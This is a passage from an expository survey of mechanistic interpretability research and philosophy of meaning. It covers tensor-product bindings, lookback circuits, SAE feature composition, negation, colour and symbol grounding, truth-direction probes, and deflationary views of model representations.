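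All three accounts have trouble explaining how models combine word meanings. The simplest way to combine vectors, adding them, ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Circuits like the one for Mary and John copy a single word to the end of a sentence, and copying "dog" doesn't record whether the dog did the biting. Compression gives a reason to build meanings from parts, but counting bits doesn't show what rule combines them. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, there are 100 million sentences of the form "dog bites man", and storing 1,100 word vectors plus a combining rule takes far less space than storing 100 million separate vectors.

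### Binding words to roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed one such rule in 1990, which multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. Let the vector for "dog" be (2, 1) and the vector for "man" be (1, 3). We can leave out "bites" because it is the verb in both sentences. Adding the two noun vectors gives (3, 4) in either order. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1). The rule multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗.

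| | "Dog bites man" | "Man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| Object | (1, −1, 3, −3) | (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Sum | (3, 1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The sums now differ, and we can recover the words from them. The average of the first two numbers and the average of the last two give the subject, because the object's numbers cancel. The result is (2, 1), or "dog", for one sentence and (1, 3), or "man", for the other.

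Nobody designs language models to work this way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether they end up with such vectors anyway. Their method, DISCOVER, goes back to a 2019 study of older networks, *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations*. It tries to reproduce a model's activations with the formula

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

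where fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the model's own space. The researchers decide in advance what the roles are, such as subject and object, or first word and second word. Training then finds the values of f, r, W and b that bring the formula closest to the real activations. Finally, the researchers put the formula's output in place of the activations and check whether the rest of the model still gives the right answer.

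They began with small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When the roles counted each letter's position from both ends of the list, the substitute vectors gave entirely correct output at least 97% of the time on average, for every design and task. When every letter had the same role, the substitutes failed on every task except sorting the letters into alphabetical order, where they should work because the original order doesn't matter.

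In seven language models, the researchers found that the activation at the full stop after a sentence held much of the information in that sentence. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the roles of subject, verb and object reproduced everything that a separately trained decoder needed to recover the words. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word position worked better than roles based on grammar. This leaves part of meaning unexplained, because position-based roles treat the dog differently in "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog", even though it does the biting in both.

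For GPT-OSS, an open model released by OpenAI, the decoder recovered 71% of the complex sentences exactly from the real activations of a middle layer and 96% from the formula's imitations of them. The second figure looks too good. McCoy and colleagues take the difference to mean that the model holds a noisy version of a clean symbolic structure. That may be so, but the formula also has the advantage of starting from the actual words of the sentence, so it can restore a word that the real activation has partly lost.

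### Moving an adjective

The experiments on GPT-OSS itself are more convincing because the model has to use the substitute activations to perform tasks. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. The researchers replaced the activations at every layer, for every token that varied between problems. The best results came from assuming that each token carries information about itself and all earlier tokens, with roles suited to the task. For example, at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet", "spy" has the role of a subject noun in relation to an object noun. With these roles, average accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

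They could also edit part of a sentence. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then usually behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moves like this worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89% of the time for phrases such as "near the gardener". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

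A model might still have an unrelated code for every pair, one for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object". To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the formula, then tried it on sentences that contained them. If the codes were unrelated, the formula could only guess which word goes where in a sentence with three omitted pairs, and would be right one time in six. It did much better than guessing on all the GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic.

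This is good evidence that these models combine words and roles systematically, at least in sentences built from templates. But it seems to conflict with earlier findings that networks often fail on new combinations. In one study, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop the regular structure only for combinations that appeared in its training data. The formula describes the finished vectors but doesn't explain how a network builds them, since networks usually have no operation for taking tensor products.

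### Looking up who did what

A circuit can keep track of roles without encoding a whole sentence in one vector. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories about characters and what they believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, and it should answer "unknown" if asked about something she couldn't have seen.

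According to Prakash and colleagues, the model numbers the characters, the containers and the drinks in the order they appear. At the word "coffee", it stores the numbers of the matching character and container, which serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their numbers to the end of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's number, "second drink". The model then uses that number to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback.

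Their best test used another story in which Carla comes first and has tea. They took the activation at the last token of that story's prompt and put it into the original run, one layer at a time. After layer 56 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the activation contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this error, because at that stage the activation should contain only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the model had simply linked Carla with her drink, we would not expect the swap to produce "beer".

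Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, reached a similar conclusion from geometry. The models read lists such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and then a question about one person. Zhou proposes that the state at the end of the question is approximately

h = c + aₚ

where c depends on the particular list and aₚ is an address for the p-th fact, the same for every list. If so, switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second should always add a₂ − a₁, whatever the names and foods are. Reversing the order of the facts should reverse the change. In three models, the change for new names had an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.93 with the average change from other lists. The average changes for the two orders had cosines of −0.82 to −0.93 with each other.

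The change also works as a steering vector. If a list of four facts begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding a₂ − a₁ to the question about Petra should produce "amaranth". Such edits selected the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. When the facts were mixed with other sentences in short paragraphs, the rates fell to 45%, 42% and 14%.

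The two accounts agree that before a model retrieves an answer, its state indicates where the answer is in the text, and the model then gets the answer from that place. Zhou also transplanted whole states from one list to another, in an experiment close to that of Prakash and colleagues, and got a similar result. The accounts differ over what the model counts. In the stories, each character has one container and one drink, so the order of characters is also the order of facts. Zhou separated the two with lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact, and in at least 96% of cases the state was closer to the address for the second fact. For sentences like "Alice loves Bob", the state also depended on whether the question was about the one who loves or the one who is loved, so order alone doesn't determine the state.

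Zhou examined only the model's state after the question. Prakash and colleagues studied much more limited stories but explain more of the process, including how the story's words acquire an address. Neither account is complete for long texts. Zhou notes that order becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models rely more on the words themselves.

These lookups also fit a result from McCoy and colleagues, who could usually change which word was in a sentence by editing only that word's token, but had to edit many tokens to change the word's role. We would expect roughly this if a word's content stays at its own token while references to it spread to other tokens.

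### When a shovel turns yellow

A model can use an address to find the right shovel, but the address doesn't determine how "yellow" modifies "shovel". If an activation is a bag of features, "yellow shovel" should have the features of a shovel plus those of yellow things. Bolik and colleagues tested this in eight models, using the sets of SAE features active on a word.

They first compared these sets with human categories. They grouped the words by the proportion of active features they shared and, separately, by the cosine between their ordinary (dense) activations. The table gives the agreement with human categories at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

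| Model | Dense activations | Best SAE feature sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Overall, the feature sets did no better than the dense activations. They scored slightly higher in the three largest Gemma models, but each Gemma figure is the best of six SAEs, which gave the feature sets more chances to score well. They also did no better on typicality, the test on which Shani and colleagues had found dense vectors weak. Their rankings of, say, birds were closer to the rankings from the model's own activations than to people's.

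In the shovel test, Bolik and colleagues compared the features active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 35 of them are still active after "yellow" is added, the loss is 15/50, or 30%, regardless of how many new features appear. Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the loss was typically between 20% and 60%. It increased with the number of adjectives, though the first one usually caused the largest loss. In deeper layers, a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's features.

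The SAE itself causes some of this loss. Some SAEs allow only a fixed number of active features, so when a new one becomes active, another must drop out. Others switch a feature off when its value falls below a threshold, even if the value has barely changed. In the smallest Gemma model, up to about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, and about 80% of those previously active features had values close to zero on the noun itself, rather than strongly negative ones. In Mistral 7B, however, nearly all such features were strongly negative, so the threshold does little to explain their loss.

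Two other explanations attribute the losses to the SAE, but neither fully accounts for them. An SAE may replace a general feature with a more specific one, such as a feature for coloured tools, but SAEs built to discourage this showed much the same losses. Alternatively, the directions for "yellow" may interfere with those for "shovel". Adding random feature directions to the noun's activation produced losses of similar size in some layers, but did not reproduce their steady increase with depth.

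SAEs can pass the test when the bag-of-features idea is true. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding up known, independent features. With a wide enough SAE, the features for a combination were nearly the union of the features for its parts. So the idea is probably too simple for real activations, although real features may also be harder for an SAE to find than artificial ones.

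The expected union is questionable because some features should disappear when words are combined. A feature that is active on a noun directly after "a" should disappear when an adjective comes between them, and losing it removes no information about shovels. A feature for living things should also disappear in "stone lion". Losing features matters only if the model loses information it needs about shovels, such as the fact that people dig with them. Researchers could test this by switching the lost features back on and checking whether the model's answers change.

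*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against plain addition without using an SAE. The researchers looked at words that belong to more than one grammatical class, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. If a model simply added a part for the word and a part for the class, the difference between noun and verb would be the same for "walk" as for "dream". In all six pretrained models they studied, there was also a remainder specific to each combination of word and class, and it grew from layer to layer. It's hard to say how much of this remainder reflects meaning, because small ReLU networks developed a slight one even when trained on a purely additive artificial language.

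### Context as a field of displacements

If a context did the same thing to every word, we could describe it with a single vector. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how far that is from the truth. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into prompts about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations and general knowledge. The displacement of a word w in context τ is

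φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the word's activation and τ₀ is the neutral prompt. If "mug" moves from (3, 1) to (4, 3), its displacement is (1, 2). The displacements of all the words make up a field, like the arrows on a wind map.

Across 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the arrows varied widely in direction, and the single strongest direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance. A detailed analysis of four models showed that the variation was partly systematic. Concrete words such as "mug" moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation from the average direction). Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (−0.22 to −0.32). These correlations are reliable, but even the strongest accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in rank.

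Different models also move words in related ways. Hu and colleagues used the pattern of displacements in one model to predict unseen displacements in another, and their predictions were better than chance. The method assumes that if "violin" moves much as "flute" does in the first model, it will also do so in the second. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge had displacement fields more like that of Qwen2.5-32B (a correlation of 0.78). Model size correlated less strongly with this similarity (0.31).

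This explains why steering with one fixed vector, which treats every word alike, works only roughly. But the prompts shift attention between aspects of a word without selecting one of its meanings. Thinking about a bank's sensory properties is different from learning that the bank is beside a river. The field also describes where the words end up without identifying the parts of the model that move them.

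### Boiling water and 100 °C

Words can also be related in ways that no sentence containing them both states. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model arranges words for the states of water, from ice to steam, the same way it arranges temperatures. They compared the steps between water words with the steps between temperatures. The step from icy to boiling water corresponds to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, and the step from cool to warm water corresponds to the step from 15 °C to 35 °C. If two water steps point in similar directions, the matching temperature steps should too.

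For 18 water words in a small Gemma model, the two patterns had a rank correlation of 0.62. Randomly reassigning the words to temperatures gave 0.31 on average and rarely more than 0.41. But a water step and its matching temperature step were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07, so the model has no single "warmer" direction for both. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" also shared none of their 20 most active SAE features. Looking only for shared features or directions would therefore have missed the connection.

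Cowley and colleagues report the same kind of match between words for argument and words for war, between ideas and food, and between importance and size. They conjecture that a word's many relations jointly determine its position, which might explain why feature manifolds bend through more dimensions than they seem to need. The shuffled pairings show that the right order matters, but they can't rule out that any two scales running from low to high would match nearly as well. A match also doesn't show that the model uses one scale when it answers a question about the other.

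### "Not", "all" and "some"

"Not" applies to almost anything, so adding the same vector every time won't work. The alternatives to a gas are liquids and solids, while the alternatives to an amphibian include mammals and birds. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a model might complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model might promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, or it might construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes the alternatives.

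One study gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without, and checked which of two answers each model preferred. The models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, which is about chance. But adding the negation shifted the scores toward the correct answer in at least 95% of pairs. For example, a model might score "bird" above "dog" by 6 for an animal that can fly, and by 1 for an animal that cannot. The negation has reduced the lead, but the model still prefers the wrong answer.

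Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention heads in later layers, which promote whatever usually goes with the words in the prompt. When they prevented those heads from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are for the best layer in each model, so they may slightly overstate the improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they found both construction and suppression, but construction mattered more. In construction, attention first brings "not" to the word it negates, and heads in the middle layers then carry a combined representation to the end of the prompt. In over 80% of examples, the outputs of these heads promoted concepts related to the negated phrase.

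There is now a fairly detailed account of negation, but only for one family of prompts. It doesn't cover the difference between "not all birds fly" and "no birds fly", which combine the same basic meanings, though the first is true and the second is false. An account based on one set of sentences also may not apply to another. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found a small group of attention heads that affect the model's sensitivity to negation, but disabling them moved the study's score in opposite directions on two datasets.

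*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a leading theory in linguistics treats quantifiers as relations between sets. "All birds fly" is true if the set of birds is contained in the set of things that fly, and "some birds fly" is true if the two sets overlap. "Many" also depends on context, since thirty people are many at a dinner but few in a stadium. "Some" is compatible with "all", but listeners often take it to mean "not all".

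There is little evidence from inside models here. It comes mainly from the syllogisms in McCoy and colleagues' study, such as "No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters." The model has to pick "No gamblers are polite agents" from a list of possible conclusions. This was GPT-OSS's worst task, at 76%, and the formula reproduced nearly all of that performance, so the model's activations record which quantifier goes with which nouns. Researchers would have to trace how the model gets from the premises to the conclusion to show that it treats "all" as a relation between sets, and DISCOVER describes only the states along the way.

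## Can the inside of a model explain what its words refer to?

If "all birds fly" is a claim about two sets, the members of those sets are animals, not vectors. A model's activations may encode the fact that penguins can't fly, but the sentence is false because of the penguins themselves. The same difficulty arises for single words. Suppose researchers had a complete account of how a model handles "gold", including every feature that is active at the word and every circuit that leads from it to "metal", "ring" or "Au". They would know how "gold" relates to other words, but it isn't obvious that they would know what makes the word refer to the metal.

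A variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggests that a model's internals can't by themselves explain what its words refer to. Imagine a distant planet that has no gold but has another yellow metal, which its people call "gold". Before either planet has modern chemistry, the two peoples happen to write exactly the same texts. Someone later trains one model on each planet's texts, in the same way. The two models have identical weights, so they have the same circuits and geometry, and they compress any text to the same number of bits. Yet it is natural to say that one model's sentences are about gold and the other's are about the other metal. If so, reference depends on something outside the model.

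### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind, the Chinese Room, in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, but still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good its answers are.

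In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, when every definition leads only to more characters. He called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that Harnad wanted to know how symbols inside a machine could mean anything without a human interpreter, whereas Searle was concerned with understanding.

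Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the things they write about, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers messages itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that nobody can learn this relation from the signals alone.

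They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away if a castaway asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière drop that prediction and allow that the castaways might never detect the octopus. The harder question is whether a perfect imitator's word "coconut" would refer to coconuts.

### Meaning as a place in a network

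Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that meaning comes from conceptual role, the relations between one internal state and others. This extends the idea of content as causal role in a circuit to concepts in general. It explains why "unicorn" is meaningful although there are no unicorns. It also implies that a model's training data and training objective can't settle whether it has meanings, and that someone has to examine how its internal states are related.

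Nearly all the relevant evidence would then be inside the model. If researchers replaced the state for "dog" with the state for "oak", the model should conclude that Rex is a plant instead of an animal. For some words, there may be no other relevant evidence. The meaning of "and" lies in the inferences it allows, such as the one from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet", and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model could learn this from text.

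One objection is that conceptual role can't determine what words like "gold" refer to, because indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent. A long series of fantasy novels can be as consistent as an encyclopedia, so something else must determine which network fits our world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) offers a partial answer. When people refer to things, they leave traces in the relations among words, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. That would explain how the model came to have a suitable network, but the explanation includes people and the things they referred to, which are outside the model.

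### Causes and training

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reference needs such outside facts. Their "vector grounding problem" is Harnad's problem applied to systems that compute with vectors. They distinguish five things researchers call grounding. Four of them connect one representation to another, by linking a word to sensations and movements, to other words, to another speaker's interpretation, or to a database. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière haven't solved the problem.

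The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about the thing through some causal chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The standard example is a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to edges. Evolution favoured such neurons because they detect edges. This history provides a standard of correctness that correlation alone does not, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed to perform its function.

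A model trained on text has only indirect causal links to the world, but the same is often true of people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can refer to it because we learned the word from others. In a blog post summarising their position, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that when developers fine-tune chatbots to give accurate answers, the training selects for internal states that help to produce true answers, because of the information those states carry. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained on the moves of a board game comes to track the board. On their account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, since a model with a camera might learn only patterns among pixels.

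Researchers can check inside the model which states carry information about uranium and whether these affect its answers. By comparing saved versions, they can also check whether fine-tuning strengthened those states. The uranium, the people who studied it and the reasons for the rewards are outside the model. Those reasons affect whether a state counts as being in error. Suppose all the people who rate a model's answers believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and reward the model for agreeing. The relevant state is in error if its function is to track the truth, but working perfectly if its function is to track what raters approve of, and the weights would be the same in either case.

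### What text preserves about colour

Colour is a good test of how much of the world's structure text can convey, because researchers can measure colours independently of language. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the arrangement of colour words in language models broadly matches that of colours in human perception. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light, and found that it did well at producing the codes of other colours.

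Most of the names in Abdou and colleagues' study were single words, such as "red". In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) used 953,522 pairs of colours and names people had made up for them, such as "mustard taxi yellow". They fitted a linear formula to predict each colour's three coordinates from the vectors for its name in three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and T5). The fit was poor and got worse as the names became more subjective. For BERT-large, the average score was 0.40 for names that contain a colour word and 0.38 for the rest, where 1 is perfect. Among yellows, it was 0.81 for names about the sun, 0.74 for bananas and 0.53 for taxis, but only 0.45 for the three groups together.

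The models did much better at comparing colours. They had to fill the gap in sentences like "Rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper", where the answer is "darker". A score of 1 means that the model ranked the right word first, and 0.5 means second. Scores for the groups of yellows ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. The models may therefore contain more information about how colours compare than the linear formula could extract, although words like "rotten" also give hints about the answer.

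A more capable model did fairly well on a different task. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly it associated each of 71 colours with each of 70 concepts, from bananas to justice. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's, but the correlation for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. The average correlation between two halves of the human sample was 0.93. Neither this study nor Imel and Zaslavsky's colour-naming tests examined the arrangement of colours in a model's activations, so they don't overturn the earlier results.

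GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, so its results don't show what text alone can teach. But text also contains information about colour. Mukherjee and colleagues specified the colours with codes like "#FFFFFF" (white), which are common on web pages, often near words about things of that colour. Each code records three measurements of a colour, so a model can learn part of the structure of colour space from text alone.

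### The same wheel with the labels moved

Even a perfect match wouldn't fix what colour words refer to. Put six colours on a wheel and suppose that a model's vectors for their names form the same wheel. The natural way to match the two is to pair "red" with red. But we can also turn one wheel by 60 degrees:

| Position of the word's vector | Word | Natural match | Match after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
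| 0° | "red" | red | yellow |
| 60° | "yellow" | yellow | green |
| 120° | "green" | green | cyan |
| 180° | "cyan" | cyan | blue |
| 240° | "blue" | blue | magenta |
| 300° | "magenta" | magenta | red |

If colour words are matched to colours on a colour wheel, the whole match can be rotated so that "red" lines up with yellow. Neighbours are still neighbours and opposites are still opposites, so the rotated match is as good as the original. If matching structure were enough for reference, "red" would therefore refer to yellow as much as to red.

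Real colours are less regular. For instance, a strong yellow is lighter than a strong blue, so a complete map of colour space would rule out most turns. But this helps only if we already know that the words are about colours. The same wheel of six vectors also fits January, March, May and so on. More text doesn't remove the problem, because we can reinterpret the other words too. "Tomatoes are red" stays true after the turn if we also take "tomatoes" to refer to lemons. The partial convergence of language and vision models is also a match between structures, so it faces the same objection.

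Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that matching structure can contribute to reference but isn't enough without causes and history. Another experiment by Patel and Pavlick illustrates why. They described small grid worlds to GPT-3 in text and gave it a few examples of which positions counted as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could then apply the terms to new grids, even in worlds they had rotated. The relations among the words were the same in the ordinary and the rotated worlds, so it was the examples that tied the words to particular directions.

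### When is a state wrong?

A state that refers to something should also be able to misrepresent it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why correlation alone has trouble accounting for such errors. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so nothing can carry false information. A theory that allows for error needs a looser notion of information or an additional element, such as the state's function.

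Harding turns her three conditions (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) into experiments. These experiments apply naturally to a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

To measure how much information a model's activations carry about truth, researchers train a probe to predict from them whether each statement is true. If half the statements are true, the labels have an entropy of 1 bit. Apart from sampling error, the probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. So a loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a statement is true.

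To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activation so that the probe becomes less certain, for example by lowering its confidence that a statement is true from 95% to 50%. If the model's answers get worse, it was using the information. Researchers should repeat the test with several probes, because nobody knows which one reads the activation most like the model does. They should also check that probes for other properties, such as topic and grammar, give nearly the same results as before. Otherwise the answers may have got worse for another reason.

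Suppose a model accepts the false statement "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey" and its activation is on the "true" side. To test whether the activation misrepresents the statement, researchers move it to the "false" side and change nothing else. If the model's answer improves, the activation was misrepresenting the statement. This differs from a model whose activations carry no information about truth, which would have no misrepresentation to correct.

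The test requires researchers to supply two things from outside the model: the fact that the capital is Ankara and a standard for what counts as a better answer. If the model places a popular myth on the "true" side, moving it to the "false" side would improve the model's score on a quiz but might make it worse at predicting what people write on the internet. The same state would then be an error for one task and not for the other. Harding leaves the choice of task to the researcher.

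### What tests of truth directions have found

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, review the early experiments. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones, and described their work as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that these probes often relied on features that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. For example, a probe that learned to detect words that belong together would be right about "Paris is the capital of France" but wrong about "Paris is not the capital of France".

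Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a state counts as a belief only if it affects behaviour in a way that fits its content. Partly in response, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built new datasets and tested interventions. Moving activations along the direction they had found made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The direction therefore both carries information about truth and affects how models behave, at least for the kinds of statements they studied. The later studies don't show that models have one direction for truth in general, and Herrmann and Levinstein now treat whether a state is a belief as a matter of degree.

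These interventions do not show whether the direction stands for truth or for something that usually goes with it, such as being widely accepted. To distinguish truth from wide acceptance, researchers would need statements that have one without the other, such as popular myths and little-known facts. They would also have to know which statements are true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, identifies this dependence on known answers as a general limit of probing.

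A method by Burns and colleagues (2022) uses no true/false labels. It searches a model's activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. If "Ankara is the capital of Turkey" gets 0.9, its negation should get 0.1. But swapping the two values would be just as consistent, so, as with the colour wheel, the method doesn't determine which end means "true".

A truth direction also doesn't record what a statement is about, since "Ankara is the capital of Turkey" and "gold is a metal" can be at the same point along it. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that recovers whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, from a model's activations after the model reads a short description of a situation.

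### Does interpretability need philosophy?

Williams and colleagues use the exchange about belief to argue more broadly that interpretability researchers should work with philosophers. They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for a direction in a model and for what it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. A study can establish one and leave the other open. Bhalla and colleagues' work on curves, for instance, is mainly about vehicles, while whether a direction stands for truth or popularity is a question about content.

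They consider the objection that interpretability researchers could do the philosophy themselves, and reply that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature. The history of truth directions partly supports this reply, since a conceptual criticism led to better experiments. But Levinstein and Herrmann also ran experiments, and answering their criticism took new data. Philosophers also disagree about what gives a state its content, so it is easier for them to tell researchers which questions to separate than to supply an agreed test.

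### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that evidence from inside models already supports a modest notion of understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
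| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | One feature is active for many descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Features that together make up a fact | Michael Jordan and being a basketball player |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit replaces memorised answers |

For the highest level, they point to "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then quickly becomes good at new ones. Its description length usually falls as this happens, as one would expect if a short rule had replaced a long list of memorised answers. They add that a model can use memorised answers and rules side by side, so it is better to ask which mechanism handles a particular task than whether the model as a whole understands.

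Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It responds to the bridge in several languages and in images, and it responds most strongly only to that bridge. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet generated text claiming that its physical form was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz connect this with the idea that concepts can be misapplied. But the researchers forced this mistake, so it is better evidence of the feature's influence than of any standard for its correct use. Beckmann and Queloz base such a standard on correction by other people or on Coelho Mollo and Millière's history of selection.

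If understanding consists of connections, it doesn't determine what a word refers to. The two models trained on the two planets' texts would make all the same connections about "gold" and reach the same level of understanding, whichever metal the word refers to in each model.

### The deflationary view

Evidence from inside language models counts strongly against the simplest deflationary view, that a model only tracks which words tend to follow which. On that view, a model predicts "dog" after "The best pet is a" because it has seen that sequence often. But researchers can replace a model's internal state for Texas with one for California and get "Sacramento", and a table of word sequences has no such state to replace.

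A more careful deflationist accepts the circuits, curves and truth directions but denies that they make a model's states about anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) draws some useful distinctions. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, although nothing in the tree reads them. Word vectors go further and encode the statistics of text in compressed form. For a state to be a representation, later processing must also respond to what the state is about, not just to its position among other states. Most of the geometric evidence concerns positions. Interventions show that these positions affect the output, but a deflationist can say that later layers respond only to position.

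The deflationist can also explain why a model's states correlate with the world. People write about bridges and capitals, so any system that compresses their writing well will have states that correlate with bridges and capitals. Every word the model produces could be predicted from a complete numerical description of it that doesn't mention bridges or capitals. Harding doesn't hold this view herself but allows that explanations in terms of representation might all be mistaken. Researchers would then have only a low-level account of how vectors change and a high-level account of which inputs lead to which outputs.

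Such an account leaves out why the output is useful. If a tourist follows a model's directions and arrives at the Golden Gate Bridge, an explanation of why the directions worked has to mention where the bridge is. The deflationist can reply that a printed guidebook would also get the tourist there, and nobody thinks its ink refers to anything by itself. The guidebook's words refer to the bridge because of how English speakers use them, and the same could be true of a model's words. This reply works well for the two planets, since each model's "gold" belongs to the language of its own planet. It also allows a model's sentence about Ankara to be true or false even if the model's activations aren't about Ankara.

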